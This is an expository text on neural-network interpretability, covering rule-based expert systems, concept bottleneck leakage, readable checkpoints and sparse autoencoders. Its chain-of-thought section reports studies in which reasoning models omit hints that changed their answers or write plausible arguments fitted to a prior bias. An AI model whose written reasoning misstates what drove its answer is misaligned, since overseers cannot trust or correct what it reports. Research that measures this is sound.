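If the memory starts with FEVER, RASH and NEWBORN-AT-HOME, the program adds MEASLES, then ISOLATE, then PHONE-CLINIC. If the renamed program starts with G1, G2 and G4, it adds G3, G5 and G6 in the same order. A reader of the second column can still work out some of the structure, such as that G5 requires G3 and that G4 has no effect on whether G3 appears. But the reader cannot tell that the program is about illness. It would work equally well as a burglar alarm, with G1 for an open door, G2 for movement in the hall and G4 for an owner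 who is away.

To recover the meanings, the reader would have to find out what puts G1 into the memory (perhaps a thermometer) and what happens in the world after G6 appears. Someone interpreting a neural network has to do the same kind of work.

Names can also become misleading when a program changes. If the programmer later deletes RASH from the first rule, the program will add MEASLES for every fever, but anyone reading the remaining rules will still take MEASLES to mean the disease. Researchers who attach English labels to the features they find in networks run the same risk.

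Good programmers keep the names in their code accurate, and accurate names are valuable because readers can learn from them what the author knew. A symbolic program produced by an automatic search would have no such author, and its tokens would look like those in the second column.

### Six thousand rules

A symbolic program can be too large for people to follow even when every name in it is accurate. The best-documented case is R1, later renamed XCON, an expert system for configuring computers. Expert systems are programs that apply specialist knowledge, usually as if–then rules, to a narrow task. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) assembled its VAX computers to order, and customers often ordered parts that wouldn't work together or forgot parts they needed. R1 took an order, made it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing where to put the roughly 90 components. A group at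 Carnegie Mellon led by John McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote about names) began working on it with DEC in 1978.

R1 was a production system that ran as an ordinary program, so it had none of the features that led Derthick and Plaut to exclude some networks from the class of symbol systems. Its rules were explicit and close to English. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, translate a sample rule into rough prose. Its conditions include that the program is currently placing a certain kind of module in a box and has already decided which module to try next. When all the conditions are met, the program starts checking whether there is panel space for a multiplexer.

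The XCON prototype that DEC tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. By 1986, after more than fifty person-years of further work, the system had about 3,500 rules, according to Bobrow and colleagues. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules a year later, with about half of them changing every year. Soloway and colleagues considered the system's performance satisfactory but found the system increasingly difficult to change. By then DEC was designing a new rule language, RIME, which it hoped would make the next version easier to maintain.

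Some of this growth was unavoidable, since DEC kept bringing out new products. Bobrow and colleagues attribute about 35 percent of 2,500 added rules to new types of computer and another 15 percent to new duties, such as laying out cables. Nearly all the rest refined the program's existing knowledge. About half of the new rules, then, made up for old ones that, though readable, were incomplete or wrong in ways people discovered only by using the program.

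A rule in such a system is hard to judge by reading it, because its effect depends on the other rules. On each cycle, a production system finds every rule whose conditions hold and then picks one to run by a general policy, such as preferring the rule with the most specific conditions. Suppose one rule puts any disk controller in the first free slot. If someone adds a rule for disk controllers in small cabinets, the old rule stops running for small cabinets, though its text hasn't changed. A system of 750 rules has 280,875 pairs of rules, and one of 6,200 has 19,216,900. The rules in most pairs don't affect each other, but a maintainer can't always tell which ones do. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace much of the trouble to rules whose function is usually left unspecified, so that a maintainer can read what a rule does and when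 but has to guess what it is for.

MYCIN, a medical expert system from Stanford, had the same gap on a smaller scale. One of its rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule is clear, but it doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. Researchers later built GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, but it could present only the rules and not the reasons for them.

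DEC's own staff provide the most direct evidence about readers. The engineers who took over R1 knew DEC's computers well but had not worked with the language R1 was written in. Polit, who worked at DEC, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that they needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it on their own. R1 had only about 1,000 rules at that point. DEC then set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, for the people who would look after its expert systems.

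### The whole and its parts

Nobody could have predicted by hand what R1 as a whole would do with a difficult order, even though someone at DEC could have explained almost any single rule in it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) has terms for this difference. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation.

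Simulatability depends mostly on size, and Lipton concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". A long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out a decision by thought alone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares methods reputed to be readable, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still simulate them.

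Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the length of a single calculation. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, endpoints. A patient could check the 20 answers behind her diagnosis in a couple of minutes, but no doctor could read the whole tree to make sure it never gives a foolish diagnosis. Someone trying to understand a system may want to do either.

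Decomposability is also less secure than it looks. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the meaning of a weight depends on the model's other inputs. Lipton points out that when a model predicts the risk of flu, the weight on "vaccinated" may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Frail people get vaccinated more often and are also more likely to fall ill, so if no other input captures frailty, the vaccination weight will partly reflect frailty as well as the effect of the vaccine.

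### Proofs without readers

Formal proofs are entirely symbolic, and in the largest ones a person can follow each step but not the whole. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

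Heule and his co-authors encoded the problem for a computer by giving each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple then yields two statements, which for 3, 4 and 5 are "at least one of these is red" and "at least one of these is blue". The program found a colouring that satisfies all the statements for the numbers up to 7,824, and proved that no colouring does so for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

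Anyone can understand the statement about 3, 4 and 5, and with some training can check any single line of the proof. But someone who read a hundred characters a second, day and night, would need more than 60,000 years to finish it. A separate program checked the proof, so mathematicians know that the answer is no, but they haven't learned from it why the colouring becomes impossible at 7,825.

People were, however, able to follow a proof that AI produced in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, together solved problem 728 on a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns when one product of factorials divides another. The solution was in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, so its correctness was not in doubt. Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematics, and the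 central idea turned out to be accessible. The proof uses Kummer's theorem, a nineteenth-century result that gives the number of times a prime divides certain numbers by counting the carries in an addition, and then looks for numbers that produce many carries.

People came to understand this proof quite well, but that took separate work, and the Lean version was already correct without it. The formal text made that work possible because it contained every step to be translated. Nobody has produced a comparable translation of the 200-terabyte proof, which consists largely of an enormous number of separate cases and may not contain an idea of that kind.

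### Concepts that carry more than their names

R1 and the colouring proof are hard to follow because they are large. A system with only a few clearly labelled parts can also mislead its readers if the labels don't match what the parts represent.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in their present form in 2020, are an attempt to build neural networks with readable parts. In one of their examples, a network takes an X-ray of a knee and estimates values for concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. A second model predicts the severity of arthritis from those values alone. The designers choose the concepts in advance and train the layer that represents them to match human annotations. If a radiologist sees that the value for bone spurs is wrong, she can correct it and get a new prediction.

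The concept values are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which allows what researchers call leakage. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with a model that had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. The model had just two concepts, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the digits it had to classify included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a second model that received only that information could do no better than guess. But the second model received the concept values as numbers, and it did considerably better than guessing.

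The extra information was in the exact values. A network trained to spot 4s might give a 9 a score of 0.04, because a 9 looks a little like a 4, and give a 1 a score of 0.001. A person would correctly read both numbers as "not a 4", but the second model can learn that 0.04 tends to go with odd digits of a certain shape. In Newell's sense, then, the value labelled "4" designates something about the shapes of other digits, relative to the second model.

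Leakage also undermines the radiologist's correction. When she changes 0.3 to 1, she means to tell the second model that there are bone spurs. But if the 0.3 also encoded, say, the patient's age, her change erases that information, and the new prediction may be worse than the old one for reasons she can't see.

Designers can close most of this gap by rounding every value to 0 or 1. Two rounded concepts allow only four combinations, whereas two 32-bit numbers allow 2⁶⁴. Rounding reduces accuracy, because it limits the model to the concepts on its list, and for most tasks nobody has a complete list. With the digits, a rounded model could only guess. Still, discrete symbols have an advantage over continuous values, because they leave less room for undeclared information.

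### Reasoning written in ordinary words

Many language models write out their reasoning, often at great length, before they answer. This chain of thought consists of ordinary words in grammatical sentences, so it has discrete tokens, composition and a public vocabulary. If symbols were enough for understanding, we could learn why a model gave an answer by reading its chain of thought.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and others were placed in the file's metadata or in what looked like leaked grading code. The researchers picked out the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, since the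 hint had presumably caused the switch, and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without using artificial hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, exactly one answer should be yes. Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. This suggests that the models were already biased towards one answer and wrote the argument to fit it. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way on 13 percent of pairs, compared with 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before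 answering.

The two results are compatible because they measure different failures. Sonnet rarely contradicted itself, but it often left out something that had changed its answer. Neither experiment shows that written reasoning is useless. Both used models from 2024 and early 2025. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps, the model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing. The hinted questions didn't require written steps, since a model can pick option C without writing anything.

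A human reader takes the words in a chain of thought to mean what they usually mean. The model also receives its earlier words as input when it produces the next one, but nothing guarantees that it uses them as a human would. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, adds that a language model performs a complete pass through its layers to produce each token. A person reading the reasoning sees the results of thousands of these passes but not what happens within them.

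### What explicit symbols are good for

Symbolic systems are still easier to work with than networks. Before R1, DEC had tried and failed three times to automate its configuration work with conventional programs. Bobrow and colleagues blame those failures partly on techniques that left the knowledge implicit, so that programmers struggled to see how the pieces interacted or to add new ones. R1 was difficult to maintain, but when it made a mistake, its maintainers could find out whether the fault lay in a rule, a missing rule or the description of a part, and fix it. By 1986 the system was handling more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders.

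Explicit knowledge can also serve purposes that its author didn't plan for. Bobrow and colleagues compare an ordinary payroll program with one that stores the tax rules as explicit statements. Both can work out a month's tax, but only the second could, without being rewritten, also work out how much an employee would save with two more deductions.

People sometimes catch a serious error by reading a model's rules. Lipton describes a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that care away. The researchers spotted the problem because one of their methods produced rules that doctors could read, including "asthma lowers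 the risk". Their neural network was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that no one would notice.

Programmers can prove that an explicit program has a particular property without anyone holding the whole program in mind. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires, under certain assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. A reader who trusts the checker only has to understand the specification.

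Some neural networks also offer this last benefit. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that networks of 300 units, designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, would give the right kind of advice in certain situations. The proofs were possible because the networks were small and their inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, had clear meanings. To prove that a language model never deceives its users, someone would first have to express deception as a formula.

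### Readable checkpoints

If explicit symbols help people inspect and correct a system, and networks are better at most tasks people want done, an obvious idea is to combine them, as neuro-symbolic models do in various ways. Yang proposes using these models to build what he calls generative interpretability, in which a model passes through several readable checkpoints on its way to an answer. Each checkpoint must hold a concept that people understand without an analysis tool. Later computation must also depend on the checkpoint, so that changing its value changes what follows.

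Yang gives the example of a system that handles refund requests. Networks read the customer's message and work out the details, and the refund amount appears as an explicit value before the system acts on it. A supervisor or another program can stop the process there and change the amount. Yang argues that when a model writes out its reasoning instead, an auditor can only reject text the model has already produced, and can't trace a fault to the computation that caused it.

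He wants several checkpoints because a single one, as in a concept bottleneck model, shows only one moment in a long calculation. He doesn't ask for a fully readable model because he thinks that would severely limit how many concepts it could represent. He counts rule-based systems among the models that people can fully read before running them, though R1's maintainers might have disagreed.

The closest existing example that Yang gives is NLProlog, a program that answers questions by building a proof in explicit steps. Inside each step, a neural network scores how similar two pieces of text are. A reader of the proof might see that the program treated "was born in" as equivalent to "is a native of", and could object if that was a mistake. The proof doesn't show why the network scored the two phrases as similar. In the refund system, a supervisor can likewise see that the amount is $800 and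 should be $80, but the checkpoint doesn't show how the network arrived at $800.

The proposal also depends on the checkpoints meaning what their designers intend, and concept bottleneck models suggest that they may not. A refund in whole dollars is fairly safe, because the next stage can do little with it except pay it. A checkpoint for "customer is upset" with a value of 0.37 is much more like the digit experiment. Yang's second condition, that later steps depend on the value, doesn't rule out leakage, because when leakage occurs, later steps do depend on the value, but in a way nobody declared.

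Yang presents no experiments and acknowledges that the idea would be hard to scale up. Most neuro-symbolic models have a small network and a narrow task, so experts can write the symbols by hand. A general-purpose model would need a vocabulary of concepts covering everything people ask of it. Yang cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s to write down everyday knowledge in formal terms, as evidence that building such a vocabulary by hand is intractable, and hopes to merge existing symbolic resources automatically instead. He also doubts that exact rules suit every kind of knowledge, since some of it, such as whether two words are nearly synonymous, is a matter of degree. Networks would therefore still do much of the processing between checkpoints. If a refund is wrong and every earlier checkpoint looks right, the error arose somewhere in that processing, and someone has to analyse the network's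 activations to find it.

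## Finding individual concepts in a network's activations

The only visible parts of a vector of 4,000 activations are the 4,000 numbers. The first step in testing whether people can understand a network is to find out whether such a vector contains separate parts that each have a meaning, as the tokens DOG and CAT do.

### Concepts as directions

Most methods for finding such parts assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network encodes a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer has two units, its activation vector is an arrow on a flat sheet. With 4,000 units the sheet becomes a 4,000-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. According to the hypothesis, the activation vector x is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions:

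x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length one, and each f measures how strongly the input involves that concept. For any one input, nearly all the f's are zero.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a network encodes "dogs" as [2.0, −0.3], "jump" as [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" as their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Such a sum is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so it can't fully represent a sentence, but it would be enough to identify which concepts are present.

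We read a concept out of a vector by taking the dot product of the vector with the concept's direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and the dot product of two perpendicular directions is 0. If all the directions were perpendicular, each reading would give exactly the right f. But a 4,000-dimensional space has room for only 4,000 perpendicular directions, and a language model that can discuss tax law, Portuguese and knitting presumably needs more concepts than that.

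### Why single units mislead

Researchers looking for concepts in trained networks have found some units that each stand for one thing, as every unit does in a localist network, but many others respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a vision network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

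A possible cause is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Two units and three features are enough to show how this works. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the feature directions is −0.5. The first unit has an activation of −0.5 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so someone who studied only that unit couldn't tell them apart. The table shows the readings for all three features when we take each one from the vector by dot product and then replace negative readings with zero, as many networks do.

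| Features present | Vector | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, removing the negative values fully corrects the readings. When two features are present at full strength, removing the negative values identifies the right two, but their readings are half what they should be. If one of the two is weak, it disappears from the readings. The vector still contains the information, because no single feature at any strength produces (0.8, 0.35), and trying combinations of features would reveal the right one. When all three features are present, they cancel out, and no method can distinguish the result from an empty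 input.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, though a larger space allows many more. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative. If 300 features are present at full strength, their stray contributions to any other reading typically add up to about 0.27, which is small enough to distinguish from a reading of 1. If 4,000 features are present, the stray contributions reach about 1 and can't be distinguished from the signal.

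Bricken and colleagues show that a unit can have mixed meanings even without superposition. They imagine a network with a single on-or-off unit and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the unit comes on only for A, the network predicts the next word perfectly for A and splits its probability evenly among three words otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit comes on for A and B, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces the error, so it favours the mixed unit. Preventing superposition alone would therefore not be enough to make units readable.

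### Looking for a known concept

If researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can train a probe to detect it. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above zero. Its weights, which are learned from labelled examples, form a direction in activation space, so a successful linear probe is evidence that the network encodes the concept more or less as the linear representation hypothesis predicts.

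Because a probe is itself trained, a powerful enough one might learn the parts of speech from vectors that merely identify the words. Its success would then be weak evidence about the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. ELMo can't have learned anything about these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

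A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags right and 71.2 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units got 97.3 percent of the real tags right and 92.8 percent of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could therefore have scored nearly as well on almost any labelling of the words. When Hewitt and Liang cut its extra layer to 10 units, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real tags hardly changed.

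Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes may be more accurate because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

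The check assumes that random labels keep the network's own information out of the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. A method that seemed highly selective by other evidence got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, so it looked like the least selective of the probes compared. A random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and the activations carry the word's identity. A high score on the control task may therefore reflect how clearly the network encodes words as well as how much the probe can memorise. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means only that we can't tell whether a probe exploited something irrelevant, so the property may still be present.

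Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them around whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task when researchers copy it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far along the reasoning is. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

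Probes with good controls give fairly strong evidence that particular concepts can be read from a network's activations. But they can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for and labeled examples of.

### Learning the concepts from the activations

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without a list of concepts. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of items while learning to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few of them. Researchers run the network they are studying on a lot of text, record the activation vectors from one layer, and train the autoencoder on those.

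The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder decides how strongly each dictionary item is present in a vector x:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The weights eᵢ and the constant cᵢ belong to item i, and the maximum replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from the items, each of which has its own direction dᵢ:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

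loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The sparsity term penalizes every item used, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread each vector over thousands of items and rebuild it perfectly, but the items would be no easier to understand than the original units. The autoencoder's directions must have a fixed length, or the loss must account for their length. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the f's and lengthening the d's.

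The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate an item's strength. If x is exactly one item at strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs avoid this, for instance by keeping only the k strongest items and dropping the penalty. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of these designs, reports that one of them rebuilt activations better than the standard kind, but human judges who didn't know which was which found the items about equally interpretable.

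The encoder's simplicity also prevents it from getting every case right, as the three directions in the plane show. Suppose an encoder item should read 1 whenever feature 1 is present, whether or not feature 2 or feature 3 is too. Then adding d₂ or d₃ to the vector must not change the item's total. In a plane, that is possible only if the item's weights are all zero, and then it gives the same reading for every input, with or without feature 1.

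Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove more generally that when features overlap, an encoder that computes each item from one weighted sum can't fully account for rival explanations. For example, a wet lawn could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler doesn't reach the roof.

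Training produces a long list of unlabeled directions. To find out what a direction might stand for, researchers collect the texts where it is most active and look for what those texts have in common. They now mostly use a language model for this second step.

### From 512 units to the Golden Gate Bridge

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 units of a one-layer language model. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of features. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072, and the team studied one with 4,096 in detail. Unlike the units, many of the features seemed to stand for one thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a network is really composed of such features or whether they are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

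A one-layer model is tiny, so it was not obvious that the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items. An average of fewer than 300 items were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. But about 65 percent of the items in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

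The best-known item stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. Anthropic checked this by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well about 1,000 of the item's activations matched the description of the item. The item also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. When Anthropic increased the item's activation while the model was running, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge whatever the question.

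Templeton and colleagues chose this item because it was easy to interpret, and it shows only that such items can exist. But the item stays the same across languages and between words and pictures, which is hard to explain as an accident of wording or to reconcile with the view that a network's activations carry no separable contents.

### One network, different dictionaries

Two programmers who open the same LISP program find the same tokens in it. Similarly, if a dictionary lists the parts of a network, a second dictionary learned from the same activations should list the same parts.

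Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each learned a dictionary of 32,768 items from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired items across the two dictionaries to make them agree as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling each to a length of one. Only 42 percent of the items were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 items from a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

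Some of the items that failed to match were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the closest item in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the items in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features a network uses.

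Some of this disagreement may matter less than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 items, on a layer of GPT-2. Matching items by decoder direction alone, they found that an average item reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Most items reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing the stable items damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of the unstable items were more likely to mention superficial patterns, such as a particular string of letters.

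The unstable items also followed a pattern. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though each run divided it differently, as two surveyors might map the same field with grids set at different angles. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives up part of the original ambition. If several divisions work equally well, the region is a property of the network, but the autoencoder determines which items it is divided into.

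### Splitting and absorption

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, which can change the items in it. A broad item in a small dictionary may split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found an item for golden retrievers in a small dictionary for CLIP, an image model. A dictionary four times the size, learned by the same method, had six items similar to it, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Neither dictionary is wrong, but they give different counts of the network's concepts for golden retrievers.

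Absorption is more troublesome because it makes an item misleading. Paulo and Belrose repeat an example from earlier work in which an autoencoder has one item for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The L item activates for most words that start with L but not for "lion", because the "lion" item already represents that word's first letter.

The sparsity term encourages an autoencoder to leave an item inactive on some inputs where its concept is present. Suppose the network encodes "starts with L" and "lion" as perpendicular directions of length one, and adds them when it reads "lion". An autoencoder that uses a separate item for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it instead learns one item of length one that points along their sum, it can rebuild the vector equally well by activating that item at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ.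 The second solution leaves the item for L inactive on "lion", so anyone who relied on that item to detect words starting with L would miss some of them and get no warning.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the most developed defence of dictionaries against these objections. They assume that a network's vectors really are sums of a few items from a fixed list, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many items for an input. In their comparison with a vocabulary, someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing alone, which the single word "tree" could have described. The word "lion" is a harder case because it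 always starts with L, so an item that merges "lion" with "starts with L" never needs correcting.

The theory predicts that small dictionaries should find the most common atoms and larger ones should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 items, and found that about 70 percent of the items in the dictionaries of about 4,000 had matches in every larger one. The theory also predicts that a broad item lost to splitting should come back once the dictionary can hold both it and its narrower relatives, and in some cases it did. They also tested whole hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and the two largest dictionary sizes recovered every level best.

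These results are evidence against the idea that atoms simply split into smaller and smaller pieces as dictionaries grow. However, they come from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, rather than from models that write text. They also don't establish that the atoms belong to the network. Dictionaries of every size could contain an atom for tennis because tennis is a common topic in the text, whatever the network does with it.

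### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

One way to separate the network's contribution from the text's is to fit a dictionary to an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the models' activations. They scored each dictionary item by how well a language model could predict its activity from a written description. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. Scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers instead gave a network fresh random input for every token.

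A random network can't produce sensible text, but it still turns the word "bridge" into much the same vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find an item for "bridge". Heap and colleagues noticed that items from the later layers of trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, while those from random networks responded to only one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference. There is also no reason to expect a random network to give similar vectors to an English phrase and a photograph of the same bridge, so the random-network result does not explain away the Golden Gate Bridge item. But it does mean a high interpretability score is poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything the network learned.

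In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but randomised part of the autoencoder. In some versions they fixed the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values. In another they let the decoder's directions change during training, but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

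The version with limited movement is not entirely random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, which can give it a component of 0.6 in any new direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, where random directions hardly overlap, that is enough to learn a good deal. A defender of autoencoders can fairly say that this baseline had most of the freedom it needed, but the version whose directions stayed completely fixed is harder to dismiss.

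Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of autoencoder on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They made each 100-dimensional vector by adding up about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some common and some very rare. All four autoencoders accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, slightly more than the minimum Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43 percent. Evidently an autoencoder can reconstruct activations quite well using the wrong features.

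### Practical tests and newer methods

If dictionaries find a network's concepts, they should be useful in practice. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes worked well, even on kinds of request they had not been trained on, while probes restricted to dictionary items did worse on unfamiliar data. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A common reply is that the test was unfair, because people already know and can label the concept of harmfulness, whereas dictionaries are meant to find concepts nobody has thought of. That is true, but success at finding such concepts is harder to measure.

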